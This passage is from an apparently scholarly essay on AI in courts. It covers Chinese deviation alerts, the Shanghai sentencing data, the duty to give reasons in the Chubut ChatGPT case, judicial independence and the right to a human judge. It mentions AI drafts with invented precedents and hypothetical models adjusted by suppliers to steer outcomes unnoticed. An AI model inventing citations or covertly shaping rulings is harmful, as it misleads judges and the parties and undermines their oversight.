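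A similar requirement already exists in practice. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo uses fieldwork and court documents to describe alerts that appear when a draft differs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some platforms also propose a correction. Judges must justify the deviation to the court's leaders before they can proceed, and Luo concludes that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning. Luo doesn't establish how many courts work this way.

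Court leaders have an official reason to want such alerts. Reforms that began in 2014 stopped them from signing off on rulings in cases they had not heard. Papagianneas (2023) explains in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* that they may still ask a judge to report on certain sensitive cases, including those that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. The leaders' advice is officially not binding and must be recorded in the file. Software that detects inconsistent drafts would make these cases easier to find.

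Chinese judges also have duties concerning similar cases, whether or not AI finds them. Guidance from 2020 requires courts to search for similar cases in certain circumstances, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020). The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) notes that this guidance does not have the status of a judicial interpretation. Rules from 2024 go further for cases in a new national database. Judges must search it, decide with reference to similar cases in it, and respond in the judgment when a party cites one. The National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures* (2024) translates these rules, which also include decisions based on the database in the evaluation of case quality. A judge might reasonably worry about how a deviation would affect that evaluation.

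| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Judges must explain in writing any rejection of AI advice | Newspaper reports since 2022 | Press report, with no basis in the 2022 Opinions |
| Judges decide, and may refuse to use AI | Supreme People's Court | National policy |
| Courts should develop software that warns of deviations | Supreme People's Court | National policy, with no stated duty to explain |
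| A warning leads to a demand for further explanation | CGTN | State media report |
| Judges must justify deviations to court leaders before proceeding | Luo | Practice found in fieldwork, extent unknown |
| Judges must search for similar cases and refer to those in the database | 2020 guidance and 2024 rules | Official requirement about cases, not AI advice |

Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. His statement restates the 2022 policy and doesn't mention the warnings. It is consistent with Luo's findings, because a judge can be solely responsible for a ruling and still have to defend it to a superior first.

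The biggest difference from the American rules is who receives the explanation, and when. In New Jersey, the judge makes the decision and gives the reason to the parties, who can appeal. In the courts Luo describes, the judge gives the reason to superiors before ruling, which is much like asking permission. The defendant may never find out that the judge wanted to rule differently.

### The Shanghai figures

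Figures from Shanghai seem to show Chinese judges deferring to AI. The city's "206" system finds similar cases and predicts sentences for prosecutors and judges. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin (2026) found from the city's prosecution service data that judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6 percent of those made without it.

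The gap of about 10 percentage points doesn't prove undue influence. The judges were accepting or rejecting a prosecutor's recommendation, and the figures don't show whether they knew that AI had helped produce it. The system learns from past verdicts, so it may help prosecutors ask for the sentence the judge would have given anyway. Judges would then agree more often even though their sentences hadn't changed.

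The cases with AI support may also differ from those without it. Most Chinese criminal defendants plead guilty in return for leniency, and by law, judges should generally accept the prosecutor's recommendation in such cases. As an invented example, suppose judges accept 80 percent of recommendations after guilty pleas and 40 percent in other cases, with or without AI. If 90 percent of the AI-supported cases but only 64 percent of the others involve guilty pleas, the acceptance rates will be 76 and 65.6 percent, almost exactly the real figures. To separate the explanations, researchers could randomly assign AI support to prosecutors and conceal it from some of the judges.

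Wu and Lin report signs of undue influence, but mainly on prosecutors, who found it hard to depart from the AI's number once they had seen it. If so, the AI may have shaped the sentence before the judge opened the file. Requiring judges to explain their deviations would not reduce that influence, and would make it harder for them to reject the prosecutor's number.

### Asking for reasons either way

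A symmetrical rule would require judges to explain their decision whether they follow a recommendation or reject it. A second case that the New Jersey Supreme Court decided alongside Mercedes's shows why this might be worthwhile. Police charged Hassan Travis with an armed robbery. He had the lowest possible scores for missed hearings and new arrests, no criminal record, a job and lifelong ties to the county, and he had turned himself in. The framework still recommended against release because it did so for anyone facing his robbery charge. The trial judge followed the recommendation and detained him.

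Since this was a detention order, the judge had to give reasons, and one of the six he listed was the recommendation itself. A court rule allowed this, and even let a recommendation against release be sufficient evidence for detention on its own. The Supreme Court changed the rule in 2018 so that a recommendation based only on the charge can't justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. People already in jail solely because of such a recommendation could ask for a new hearing, but Travis had pleaded guilty by then, so the ruling came too late for him. If judges had to explain only deviations, they could have kept following these recommendations without revealing that they had no other reason.

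The Travis case also shows how a symmetrical rule can fail in practice. A judge who deviates has to come up with a reason, while a judge who complies can just cite the score, unless the rule bars using the recommendation as its own justification. Federal sentencing has a milder form of this problem, since judges must give reasons for every sentence but can usually be brief when they stay within the range.

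The time required is a more serious objection. If each explanation takes three minutes and judges deviate in 18 percent of cases, a one-sided rule takes 54 minutes per 100 defendants, and a symmetrical one takes five hours. In the 82 cases where they follow the recommendation, busy judges would probably write a stock sentence saying they had considered it and found it appropriate. That sentence wouldn't help an appeal court or the people who maintain the tool.

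Courts could save time by requiring full reasons only when the outcome is severe, as New Jersey does for detention, or only when a party disputes the recommendation. China's 2020 guidance has a similar rule that if a party cites one of the Supreme People's Court's official guiding cases, the judgment must state whether it applies and why, according to China Law Insight. If lawyers disputed a quarter of recommendations, such a rule for risk scores would take 75 minutes per 100 defendants, not much more than a one-sided rule. It would work only where the defense can see the recommendation and has a lawyer to dispute it. Wu and Lin found that defense lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it.

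Even a well-designed symmetrical rule would equalize only the work of explaining, and not the blame that a judge risks by releasing someone.

The case for requiring reasons both for following and for rejecting a recommendation is strongest when a decision could put someone in jail or prison, because a mistake there does serious harm and the judge should be giving reasons anyway. For routine conditions such as phone check-ins, it is probably enough to require a single honest sentence when the judge rejects the recommendation, provided that the explanation goes to the parties and nobody counts it against the judge. Neither rule works well when a language model drafts the ruling. The draft already includes several pages of reasons for accepting it, so a judge who agrees can satisfy the first rule by signing, while a judge who disagrees has to write a ruling from scratch.

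## Reasons for judgment when AI has helped to write them

A judge who signs an AI-drafted ruling may not have thought of any of the reasons it gives the parties, or even read them. Whether that breaks the law depends on what the duty to give reasons requires, which differs between Europe and the United States.

### The duty in European law

Eusebio Ruiz Torija had rented a bar in Madrid since 1960. In 1988 the landlord sued to evict him because the bar contained gaming machines that belonged to someone else. Ruiz Torija replied that the machines were lawful and that the landlord had missed the fifteen-year deadline for suing. The first court ruled for him without deciding whether the landlord had sued too late. The appeal court ordered his eviction without mentioning the deadline.

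In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held by eight votes to one that a Spanish appeal court had violated Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights by not addressing Ruiz Torija's argument about a deadline. Courts must give reasons, but they don't have to answer every argument in detail, and how much they must say depends on the kind of decision. The deadline argument needed "a specific and express reply" because it would have decided the case if it was right. Without a reply, nobody could tell whether the Spanish judges had rejected the argument or overlooked it. The European Court did not consider whether the argument was correct. It also refused to compensate Ruiz Torija for his financial losses, because it could not speculate about what the appeal court would have decided if it had addressed the deadline.

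*The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (Hendrickx, 2024) calls this duty to give reasons formal, because it requires a judgment to contain reasons whether or not they are correct. Brazil and Mexico have a substantive duty, which demands a fuller justification. Even the formal duty is partly about whether the accused can understand the verdict. The European Court of Human Rights lets juries convict without giving reasons if the accused can understand the verdict in some other way, for example from precise questions the judge put to the jury.

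It also matters who gives the reasons. In *Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017), a single judge convicted two men of theft and then retired without writing reasons for the convictions. Three years later, two judges who had taken no part in the trial wrote the reasons. The European Court found a violation of Article 6.

Reasons can therefore fail by leaving out something decisive or by coming from the wrong person. AI should make such omissions rarer, since a language model can list every argument in the file and answer each one. But its answers are weaker evidence that a judge has considered the arguments. If the Madrid court had replied to the deadline argument, Ruiz Torija would have known that the judges had considered it, whereas a reply in an AI draft may show only that the model processed it.

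### The duty in American law

Hendrickx writes that common-law countries impose no general duty to state reasons. In the United States, due process sometimes requires officials to give them. In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), for example, the Supreme Court held that a state must give a parolee written reasons for revoking parole. But in *Harris v. Rivera* (1981), the Court held that the Constitution does not require a state judge to explain an acquittal, even one that looks inconsistent with a co-defendant's conviction.

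American judges' duty to give reasons comes mostly from statutes and court rules, which leave large gaps outside federal sentencing. A federal judge who tries a civil case without a jury must state factual findings and legal conclusions, but usually need not do so when ruling on a motion. Juries give no reasons, and some appeals courts can uphold a judgment in one line. An American litigant who suspects that AI wrote a ruling will therefore often do better to challenge the ruling's mistakes than to claim that the judge gave no proper reasons.

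### Cause, grounds and text

The cause of a decision is whatever led the judge to it. The grounds are the facts and rules that justify it, and the text is the wording that states them. Suppose a judge releases Sam, the hypothetical bicycle thief, because he resembles the judge's favorite nephew, but the ruling cites Sam's new job and fixed address. The resemblance caused the decision, but the release is still justified if the job and address are real and are sufficient grounds for it. Courts can rarely review causes, and there is no general agreement that judges must disclose them.

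AI can affect any of the three, with different legal results. The table's last column applies the European cases above to AI. Those cases concerned human authors, so the column is a prediction and not settled law.

| What happened | Are the stated grounds the judge's own? | Breach of Article 6? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge decides and writes, and AI polishes the text | Yes, if the judge rereads it | No |
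| AI drafts outcome and reasons, and the judge checks them and agrees | Yes, by adoption | Probably not |
| AI drafts outcome and reasons, and the judge signs without reading | No | Probably, but hard to prove |
| The judge follows a secret score and cites only other factors | Yes, but the main one is missing | Probably, but hard to prove |

Using AI to polish a judge's written reasons is harmless unless it changes the grounds for the decision. If the judge wrote that a witness "was unreliable about the time" and the model shortened this to "was unreliable", the ruling now rejects everything the witness said.

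A judge who heard the case, checked the draft against the file and would defend each paragraph has adopted its reasons, and the defendant seems to have lost nothing. A judge who signs the same draft unread may still produce a text that passes the *Ruiz Torija* test, because it answers every decisive argument. The better view is that this breaches Article 6 anyway, for much the same reason as in the Slovenian case: the person responsible for the decision has not given reasons for it. It also raises the separate question of whether the judge has delegated the decision itself. Many real cases will fall in between, with a judge who reads the draft, finds it plausible and signs it.

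The most troubling case is a ruling that hides the judge's reliance on a score, even though no AI helped to write it. Suppose a judge sends a defendant to prison mainly because of a high COMPAS score but writes only about the seriousness of the offense. The judge treated the score as evidence about the defendant, so it was one of the grounds for the decision, and the defendant can't appeal against a ground that the ruling leaves out. The judge would have to answer a decisive challenge to the score, but a defense that didn't know the score mattered has no reason to raise one, and the judgment then looks complete. Wisconsin's rule that judges must name independent factors doesn't prevent this, because a judge can list them after the score has decided the sentence.

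The duty to give reasons can't reveal every influence on a decision. If the score shifted the judge's starting point without the judge noticing, it was a cause of the decision but not one of the judge's reasons, and even an honest judge would leave it out of the judgment.

### Hendrickx's three aims

Hendrickx, a legal researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that the duty serves three aims: transparency, accountability and legitimacy. AI affects each differently.

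Transparency lets the parties understand a decision and choose whether to appeal. Hendrickx argues that judges can't justify relying on a tool whose workings they don't understand. This is convincing for a risk score, which nothing but the tool supports, but less so for a draft judgment. If a draft concludes that a contract is void because a signature is missing, the judge can check the contract and the statute without knowing how the model wrote the draft. An invented precedent in the judgment, though, might lead a party to give up a good appeal.

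Many judges never face an election, so the public can hold them accountable mainly through the reasons they give. Hendrickx responds to the objection that judges are black boxes too, since nobody can see inside their heads, by arguing that people who explain a decision can then govern themselves by the explanation. If a judge writes that a new job outweighs one missed hearing, the next defendant with a new job can cite that reason. A judge who signed the draft without reading it doesn't know about this commitment, but one who read and adopted it is as committed as if they had written it. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to careless signing than to AI drafting.

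Hendrickx also points out that a fault in a model used by a whole court system could affect every case in that system, whereas one judge's bad habit affects only that judge's cases.

Legitimacy is the belief that courts deserve their authority. Hendrickx thinks AI could strengthen it by speeding up cases and by acting as a "virtual sparring partner" that criticizes a judge's argument before anyone else does. But AI could weaken legitimacy if private companies' choices shape the law without anyone noticing, for example through training data. Hendrickx reports that the Netherlands publishes about 4 percent of its judgments and Belgium about 1 percent, so published cases are a small and possibly unusual sample for training a model.

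In 2024 Hendrickx concluded that using generative AI in courts was inappropriate for now, partly because language models could not reason. That reason is out of date, but the concerns about data, companies and public trust don't depend on it. More capable models may make these concerns more pressing, since judges will have less reason to check the models' drafts.

### The Chubut conviction

In June 2025, Carlos Rogelio Richeri, a criminal judge in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced Raúl Amelio Payalef to two and a half years in prison for robbing an apartment in Esquel. The main evidence was footage from neighborhood security cameras and an expert's comparison of it with Payalef and his car. Payalef's lawyer had objected to the footage because the prosecution produced no formal records at trial of how police extracted it, and to the comparison because the date on the expert's report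 differed from the examination date given to the defense.

In point IV of the judgment, Richeri rejected both objections. The line just above it translates as "Here is point IV, re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, the local criminal appeal court, noticed the chatbot's line while examining the objections, although neither side had complained about it. The court annulled the conviction on its own initiative in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025). The judges relied on the province's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which the highest court in Chubut had adopted two months before the conviction. These rules allow AI as an aid but require human control and protection of personal data. The appeal judges found that Richeri had apparently entered the names of people in the case, and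 that a judge who leaves a chatbot's message in a judgment can't have supervised it properly. Because he had not recorded his use of AI or his instructions to it, the parties and the court could not trace his reasoning. The appeal judges thought he had probably delegated the decision on point IV, and likened this to delegating work to subordinate staff, which judges are banned from doing. They ordered a new trial. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reported that Richeri would face an investigation.

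On March 13, 2026, five months after the annulment, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, the province's highest court, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court held that a judgment is void only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. Appeal courts review whether the stated reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent, and judges don't have to document the tools they used to reach them. The AI rules bind judges as a matter of professional duty, but breaking them does not by itself void a ruling. The court sent the case to a new panel of the appeal court to decide the defense's original complaints.

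The two courts disagreed about which of the three things an appeal court may examine. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel wanted to know what had caused the decision, while the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut looked only at the grounds in the text. The higher court has a good point, because the defense's objections, such as whether the missing records made the footage unreliable, can be tested without knowing who composed point IV. The chatbot's line is also ambiguous. "Re-edited" implies an earlier version, and if Richeri wrote that version himself, the AI may only have polished it.

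But the higher court's approach has a serious weakness. It told the lower court to accept that the reasons were the judge's own, and it held that deliberation is secret. That secrecy protects a judge's thinking, but the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel suspected that the judge had not deliberated on point IV. A defendant in Payalef's position must show concrete harm and has no right to the records that might reveal it. The Cámara admitted that it would never have discovered the AI use without the stray line.

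El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the defense in a Colombian trial for sexual offenses against a child found a draft conviction in the digital case file before closing arguments. The draft showed signs of AI use, assessed the evidence and imposed 18 years in prison. Colombia's Supreme Court found that the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial needed protection, and overturned a lower court's decision. AI makes it much easier to draft a conviction that early, but the timing would have been a problem even if a person had written every word, because a conviction drafted before the defense has finished suggests that the rest of the argument can't matter.

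### Law clerks and reasons found afterward

Defenders of AI drafting can point out that law clerks already write many judgments and that judges often decide first and look for reasons later. If the law tolerates both, it seems arbitrary to object when a computer supplies the reasons.

Courts have accepted judgments containing text written by other people. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a judge had announced the result and then asked the winner's lawyer to draft the findings. The US Supreme Court criticized judges who copy such drafts word for word but treated the findings as the judge's own. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a judge had copied 321 of the ruling's 368 paragraphs from the winning side's written argument. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone does not invalidate a judgment. The test is whether a reasonable person would conclude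 that the judge had not considered the issues independently.

That is a sensible test for AI drafts too, but it is harder to apply to them. The losing side in British Columbia could compare the ruling with the winner's argument and count the copied paragraphs, but Payalef had nothing to compare point IV with.

A clerk also differs from a language model in ways that help the judge. The clerk has usually discussed the case with the judge before drafting, can say which part of the argument seemed weak, and can lose the job for inventing a precedent. A model can list weak points if asked, but its account may not reflect how it produced the draft. These differences don't excuse a judge who signs a clerk's draft without reading it, so the comparison with clerks shows at most that signing an unread AI draft is no worse than an existing bad practice.

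A judge's staff may also use AI to draft rulings. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel cited the case of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, who had to withdraw a 2025 ruling in a securities case over false references to earlier decisions. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an error-filled order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs in education. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October 2025, both judges blamed their staff's use of AI. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. The lawyers in the two cases found the mistakes because they knew the precedents and the record, but a defendant without a lawyer might have missed them.

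The point about reasons found afterward is stronger, because judges often do react to a case before they have an argument. But writing the argument tests that reaction. A judge who tries to explain why a defendant must stay in jail may find that the explanation doesn't work, and change the decision. A language model removes this test, because it will write a fluent case for detention and an equally fluent one for release. The judge can no longer take ease of writing as a sign that the decision is sound.

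A careful judge could use this to advantage by asking for both drafts and reading the file to see which one it supports. That would probably be a better test than writing only one side, though it would take longer than signing the first draft.

### Disclosing the use of AI

The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel thought judges must record in the judgment what help they asked AI for. The passages it quoted from the province's rules contain no such requirement, so it inferred one from the principles of transparency and supervision. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut answered that a judge who had to account for every source consulted or discarded would lose some independence.

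Disclosing AI use would help the parties most by telling them what to check. Someone who knows that a model drafted the legal section will look up every citation. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, made such a disclosure in 2024, in a case about a store robbery. He asked ChatGPT and other models what "physically restrained" ordinarily means and published their answers in a separate opinion, so readers could decide whether the answers supported his interpretation.

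A duty to disclose every use would achieve much less. Standard legal databases now include AI search, so most rulings would soon contain the same disclosure, and readers would ignore it. Requiring technical detail also has drawbacks. Hendrickx favors exploring a stricter duty to give reasons but warns that it could overwhelm the parties with information, take up the time that AI was supposed to save, and make judges answer for software that companies designed.

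The EU's AI Act probably won't settle the matter. It requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A signed judgment would usually fit the exemption, even though a signature doesn't prove that the judge read the draft.

Tying disclosure to what the AI contributed makes more sense. Judges who consider a risk score or a recommended outcome should tell the parties, preferably before ruling. They should also disclose when a model drafted the reasons on a disputed point. Spelling corrections and database searches need no mention.

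Courts could also keep the instructions and drafts without publishing them. If lawyers could read these records freely, judges would stop testing doubtful ideas on a chatbot and lose the benefit of having them challenged. A higher court could instead inspect the records in private when a concrete sign suggests that something went wrong, such as an invented case or a chatbot's message left in the judgment. In Chubut, the higher court might have learned from such a record within minutes whether Richeri had asked the chatbot to decide point IV or only to tidy it up.

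## Judicial independence and the claim to a human judge

A record of a judge's exchanges with a chatbot could help a higher court find out whether the judge or the chatbot decided a disputed point. It could also let a court president, a ministry or the company that stores it see which way the judge was leaning before the ruling.

The UN's Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary require judges to decide without improper influence, "direct or indirect, from any quarter or for any reason". Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, applies this standard to the software courts use in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025). She is an independent expert, and her reports don't bind governments. Indirect influence is harder to recognize than direct influence, because a tool can change what judges do without anyone giving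 an order.

### Influence without orders

Suppose a tool recommends detention for the riskiest 10 percent of defendants, and an official raises the setting to 15 percent. The recommendation then changes from release to detention for 50 of every 1,000 defendants. Kentucky's 2011 recommendation changed about 15 of every 100 bail decisions it covered. If judges reacted as strongly to this change, seven or eight more of every 1,000 defendants would go to jail, even though every judge could still reject the recommendation.

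This doesn't always threaten independence. Judges must apply the law, and a legislature may make bail law stricter or, as in Kentucky, more lenient. But Kentucky's legislature acted through a public statute that voters could read and lawyers could challenge. An official who changes a setting in the software can have the same effect without a vote, and defense lawyers may never learn of it. Even a published setting would threaten independence if it singled out certain parties, such as people suing the government.

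Thresholds are only one way to do this. Someone who chooses which past rulings a model learns from can affect every draft it produces. Satterthwaite points out that a summary of the evidence, though it recommends nothing, can also steer a judge by leaving something out or playing it down. The judge can't reject an omission without knowing about it.

### Government

Software can affect a case before a judge opens the file. Poland's justice ministry introduced a system that assigns cases to judges at random. According to Satterthwaite, it gave 56 cases to one judge in a single draw and few or none to others. The authorities had not published the source code, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the cause was chance, an error or manipulation. In February 2025, a Warsaw court referred the matter to the CJEU.

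Satterthwaite warns that such a system could send cases against the government to judges who favor the government, but does not find that this has happened in Poland. The freedom to deviate would not protect against this, because independent-minded judges could not use it in cases they were never assigned.

Governments can also punish judges for deviating from algorithmic recommendations, a danger that the UN Secretary-General has raised. An official who wanted to find lenient judges once had to read their rulings, but with a risk tool the official can rank judges by how often they deviate. This rate is a poor measure of the quality of a judge's decisions, but a judge can still lose reappointment if the person deciding it trusts the rate.

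### Court superiors

Pressure can also come from inside the courts. In *Parlov-Tkalčić v. Croatia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights said that judges must be free from undue influence by fellow judges and court presidents as well as by outsiders. The alerts in some Chinese courts exert such influence by making judges justify unusual drafts to their superiors.

Milder versions could arise anywhere. The Secretary-General's concerns include software that court managers use to set efficiency targets. A judge who accepts AI drafts will usually finish more cases than one who rewrites them, so a target for finished cases penalizes rewriting even if nobody monitors departures from the drafts. In the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT, researchers could tell from logs what kinds of questions judges were asking. Their purpose was harmless, but a court president with the same data could find out which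 judges were considering an unpopular result.

Satterthwaite's main remedy is to have judges decide which tools courts adopt. This would protect the judiciary from ministers and companies, but it gives less protection to a junior judge who disagrees with senior ones. A separate judgment in the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) describes such a policy. The country's judges resolved at a conference to keep ownership and control of the AI systems they use. They also wanted the training data to reflect the constitution's values and the case law that carries out its promise of social change. But somebody has to choose the cases, and a magistrate who thinks a line of them is wrong would work with a tool that favors it. The choice is easier to defend if the judges who make it publish the list of cases.

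### Suppliers

A supplier is unlikely to care who wins a particular case, but its commercial decisions can affect thousands of cases. For example, a company might retrain its model to avoid disturbing language, and the model's summaries of assault cases might then begin to understate the victims' injuries. The company would not have meant to influence sentencing, and judges would have no reason to suspect that the summaries had changed.

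Satterthwaite worries that courts have few companies to choose from and may become dependent on one. A badly drafted contract could force a court to keep paying or lose access to its own data. A supplier may also be a party before the court that uses its model. If the supplier faces a consumer lawsuit, the plaintiff could reasonably object if the judge used the supplier's model to summarize the evidence.

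The supplier can be the government itself, as in Malaysia, where a company owned by the Sarawak state government developed the sentencing tool. A judge can also bring a supplier into the court without a contract or any consultation, by using a public chatbot. In a 2023 survey by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, 44 percent of the judges and other court professionals who replied had used AI for work, but only 9 percent said their organization had issued guidelines.

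### The case for a right to a human judge

Satterthwaite concludes from Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that parties are entitled to a human judge. The article guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, treats this guarantee as an absolute right. If Satterthwaite is correct, no state could give up human judges to clear a backlog, even one as large as Brazil's 80 million pending cases.

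The report gives several reasons for keeping human judges, mostly from judges whom Satterthwaite consulted. Some thought family cases required human understanding. Others thought that only a human verdict could respect a defendant's dignity, or that AI cannot reason. The claim that AI cannot reason is out of date. Pakistan's Supreme Court, which Satterthwaite quotes, based the legitimacy of justice on the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened". That is a good reason to keep human judges while people feel this way, but it would weaken if they came to trust machines more.

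Satterthwaite's account of outside influence supports a more durable argument. A judge under pressure can refuse, explain the refusal publicly and rely on secure tenure, whereas a model can be replaced overnight by whoever controls it. Even if a law barred the government from altering the model, whoever maintained it would have power over every case without hearing any of the parties. Human judges are open to pressure too, but a government that wanted to change how Kentucky's 433 bail judges decide would have to win them over or replace them one at a time. If a single model did their work, the government could change how all those cases are decided with one update.

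*The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, derives the right from the text of the country's constitution. Section 34 guarantees a fair public hearing before a court, section 165 gives judicial authority to the courts, and section 174 allows a suitably qualified "woman or man" to become a judge, who must then swear an oath. The analysis also cites two Constitutional Court rulings, one requiring judges to account for their decisions by giving reasons and another treating proper consideration of the case as part of a fair hearing. If the court itself has to consider the case, a judge can't leave that to a machine.

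This is convincing as a reading of South African law. It is less helpful elsewhere, because the covenant refers to a "tribunal" without specifying who or what can sit on one. Its drafters surely assumed that judges would be human, but they never had to decide whether to require it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if its answers were right. An AI system might accurately predict how a good judge would decide a case, but its prediction would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. The argument is philosophical and doesn't depend on any constitution.

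None of these arguments rules out AI assistance, and it isn't clear that they rule out letting parties choose an AI judge. Satterthwaite says that people with small claims should not have to give up a human judge, which may leave them free to give one up voluntarily. The American Arbitration Association already offers AI-driven arbitration, where the parties choose a private decision-maker instead of a court. A criminal defendant, by contrast, is prosecuted by the state and can't take the case elsewhere.

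### The case against it

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in 2019 that people should evaluate an AI judge by its opinions, not by how it produces them. The AI would be good enough for the job if experts found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of an average human judge. Volokh chose persuasiveness as the standard because lawyers often disagree about which result is correct. If someone objected that a machine has no compassion, Volokh could answer that a party needs only the ruling to be compassionate.

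The test is a sensible way to choose a drafting assistant, but it is weak protection for independence. If a supplier adjusted its model to favor landlords, the opinions against tenants might still be fluent enough to persuade the experts, especially if they read each one separately. The supplier could also change the model a month after the experts tested it.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, an American law professor, considers four possible grounds for such a right: the overall accuracy of decisions, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and harm to others. Huq finds that none of them justifies a general right, and argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 100 people a 20 percent risk of missing court,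 about 20 of them will miss it.

Huq's proposal would be useful to Sam because a court can check calibration against records but can't check whether a judge listened. However, the proposal is designed for predictions, and a ruling that a contract is void contains no predicted probability to compare with later events. Calibration therefore can't replace a human judge in such cases.

Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, objects that critics compare AI with an ideal judge instead of a real one. Winter argues that AI only has to be better than people, not perfect, and that if it is better, states may even have a duty to use it. Winter's main evidence is Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of New York bail decisions. Winter cites its headline figures and stresses that the model could have reduced crime and racial disparities at the same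 time. The simulation has the limits described earlier.

In the same chapter, however, Winter calls the threat to judicial independence from more advanced AI far greater in the long term than bias or secrecy, and admits that it remains unclear how to protect that independence. The three writers have a good answer to people who want human judges because machines make mistakes, but no comparable answer to the question of who would control the machine.

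### Language models and judges on the same cases

Posner and Saran tested how well language models follow the law by giving them cases that real judges had already decided in experiments. Their first study, posted in January 2025, used the war crimes appeal described earlier. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either remorseful or defiant and an earlier ruling favored either upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

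Posner and Saran report that when the earlier ruling favored conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times. The judges upheld it about 40 percent of the time, and law students in another experiment about 91 percent. Posner and Saran also tried and failed to make the model decide more like a judge by prompting it.

Only 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each comparison depends on a handful of people. The earlier ruling was persuasive, not binding, so a judge who declined to follow it broke no rule. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because the trial judgment and the earlier ruling were too long for it, so it worked from summaries it wrote itself.

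*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary dispute, which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is seriously injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

Klerman and Spamann created eight versions of the case by varying which of the two states the accident happened in (both friends lived in the other), whether the driver or the injured woman was more sympathetic, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming applies the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived. The judges had 50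 minutes. GPT-5 received the same documents and decided each version 25 times, for a total of 200 decisions. Posner and Saran then repeated the test with other models.

| Decision-maker | Developer | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 92% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 90% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 75% |
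| 61 federal judges | – | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 50% |

The judges followed the law 52 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would, but Posner and Saran doubt that every departure was an error. South Dakota's test is a flexible standard under which a judge could reasonably give more weight to where the accident happened, while Wyoming's rule allows no such discretion. On average across the four versions for each state, the judges followed the law about 77 percent of the time in Wyoming and 45 percent in South Dakota. GPT-5's lead is therefore still large in Wyoming, where the right answer is clear, at 23 points.

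Posner and Saran suggest two reasons why judges departed from the legally correct result. Some made simple mistakes, most often about where the injured woman lived. Others probably thought it unjust to apply a cap that would cut her compensation by two-thirds. Only 31 percent of the judges applied the cap, although the law required it in 46 percent of their cases. GPT-5 applied it whenever the law required.

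Other research is less favorable to language models. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and did not match people's. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers. These critics are mainly concerned with judges who ask a model what a word in a contract or statute means. GPT-5 had an easier task, because it received both sides' arguments and the full text of every source they cited. Its perfect score is good evidence that it can apply law that lawyers have already found for it, but the experiment didn't test whether it can decide which witness is lying.

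### Whether accuracy answers the objection

In a routine case with half a million dollars at stake for the parties, 61 federal judges got the law wrong more often than machines did. This weakens the case for human judges to the extent that it rests on the worry that machines make legal errors. A right to a human judge also has drawbacks, which fall on the people harmed by a judge's mistakes.

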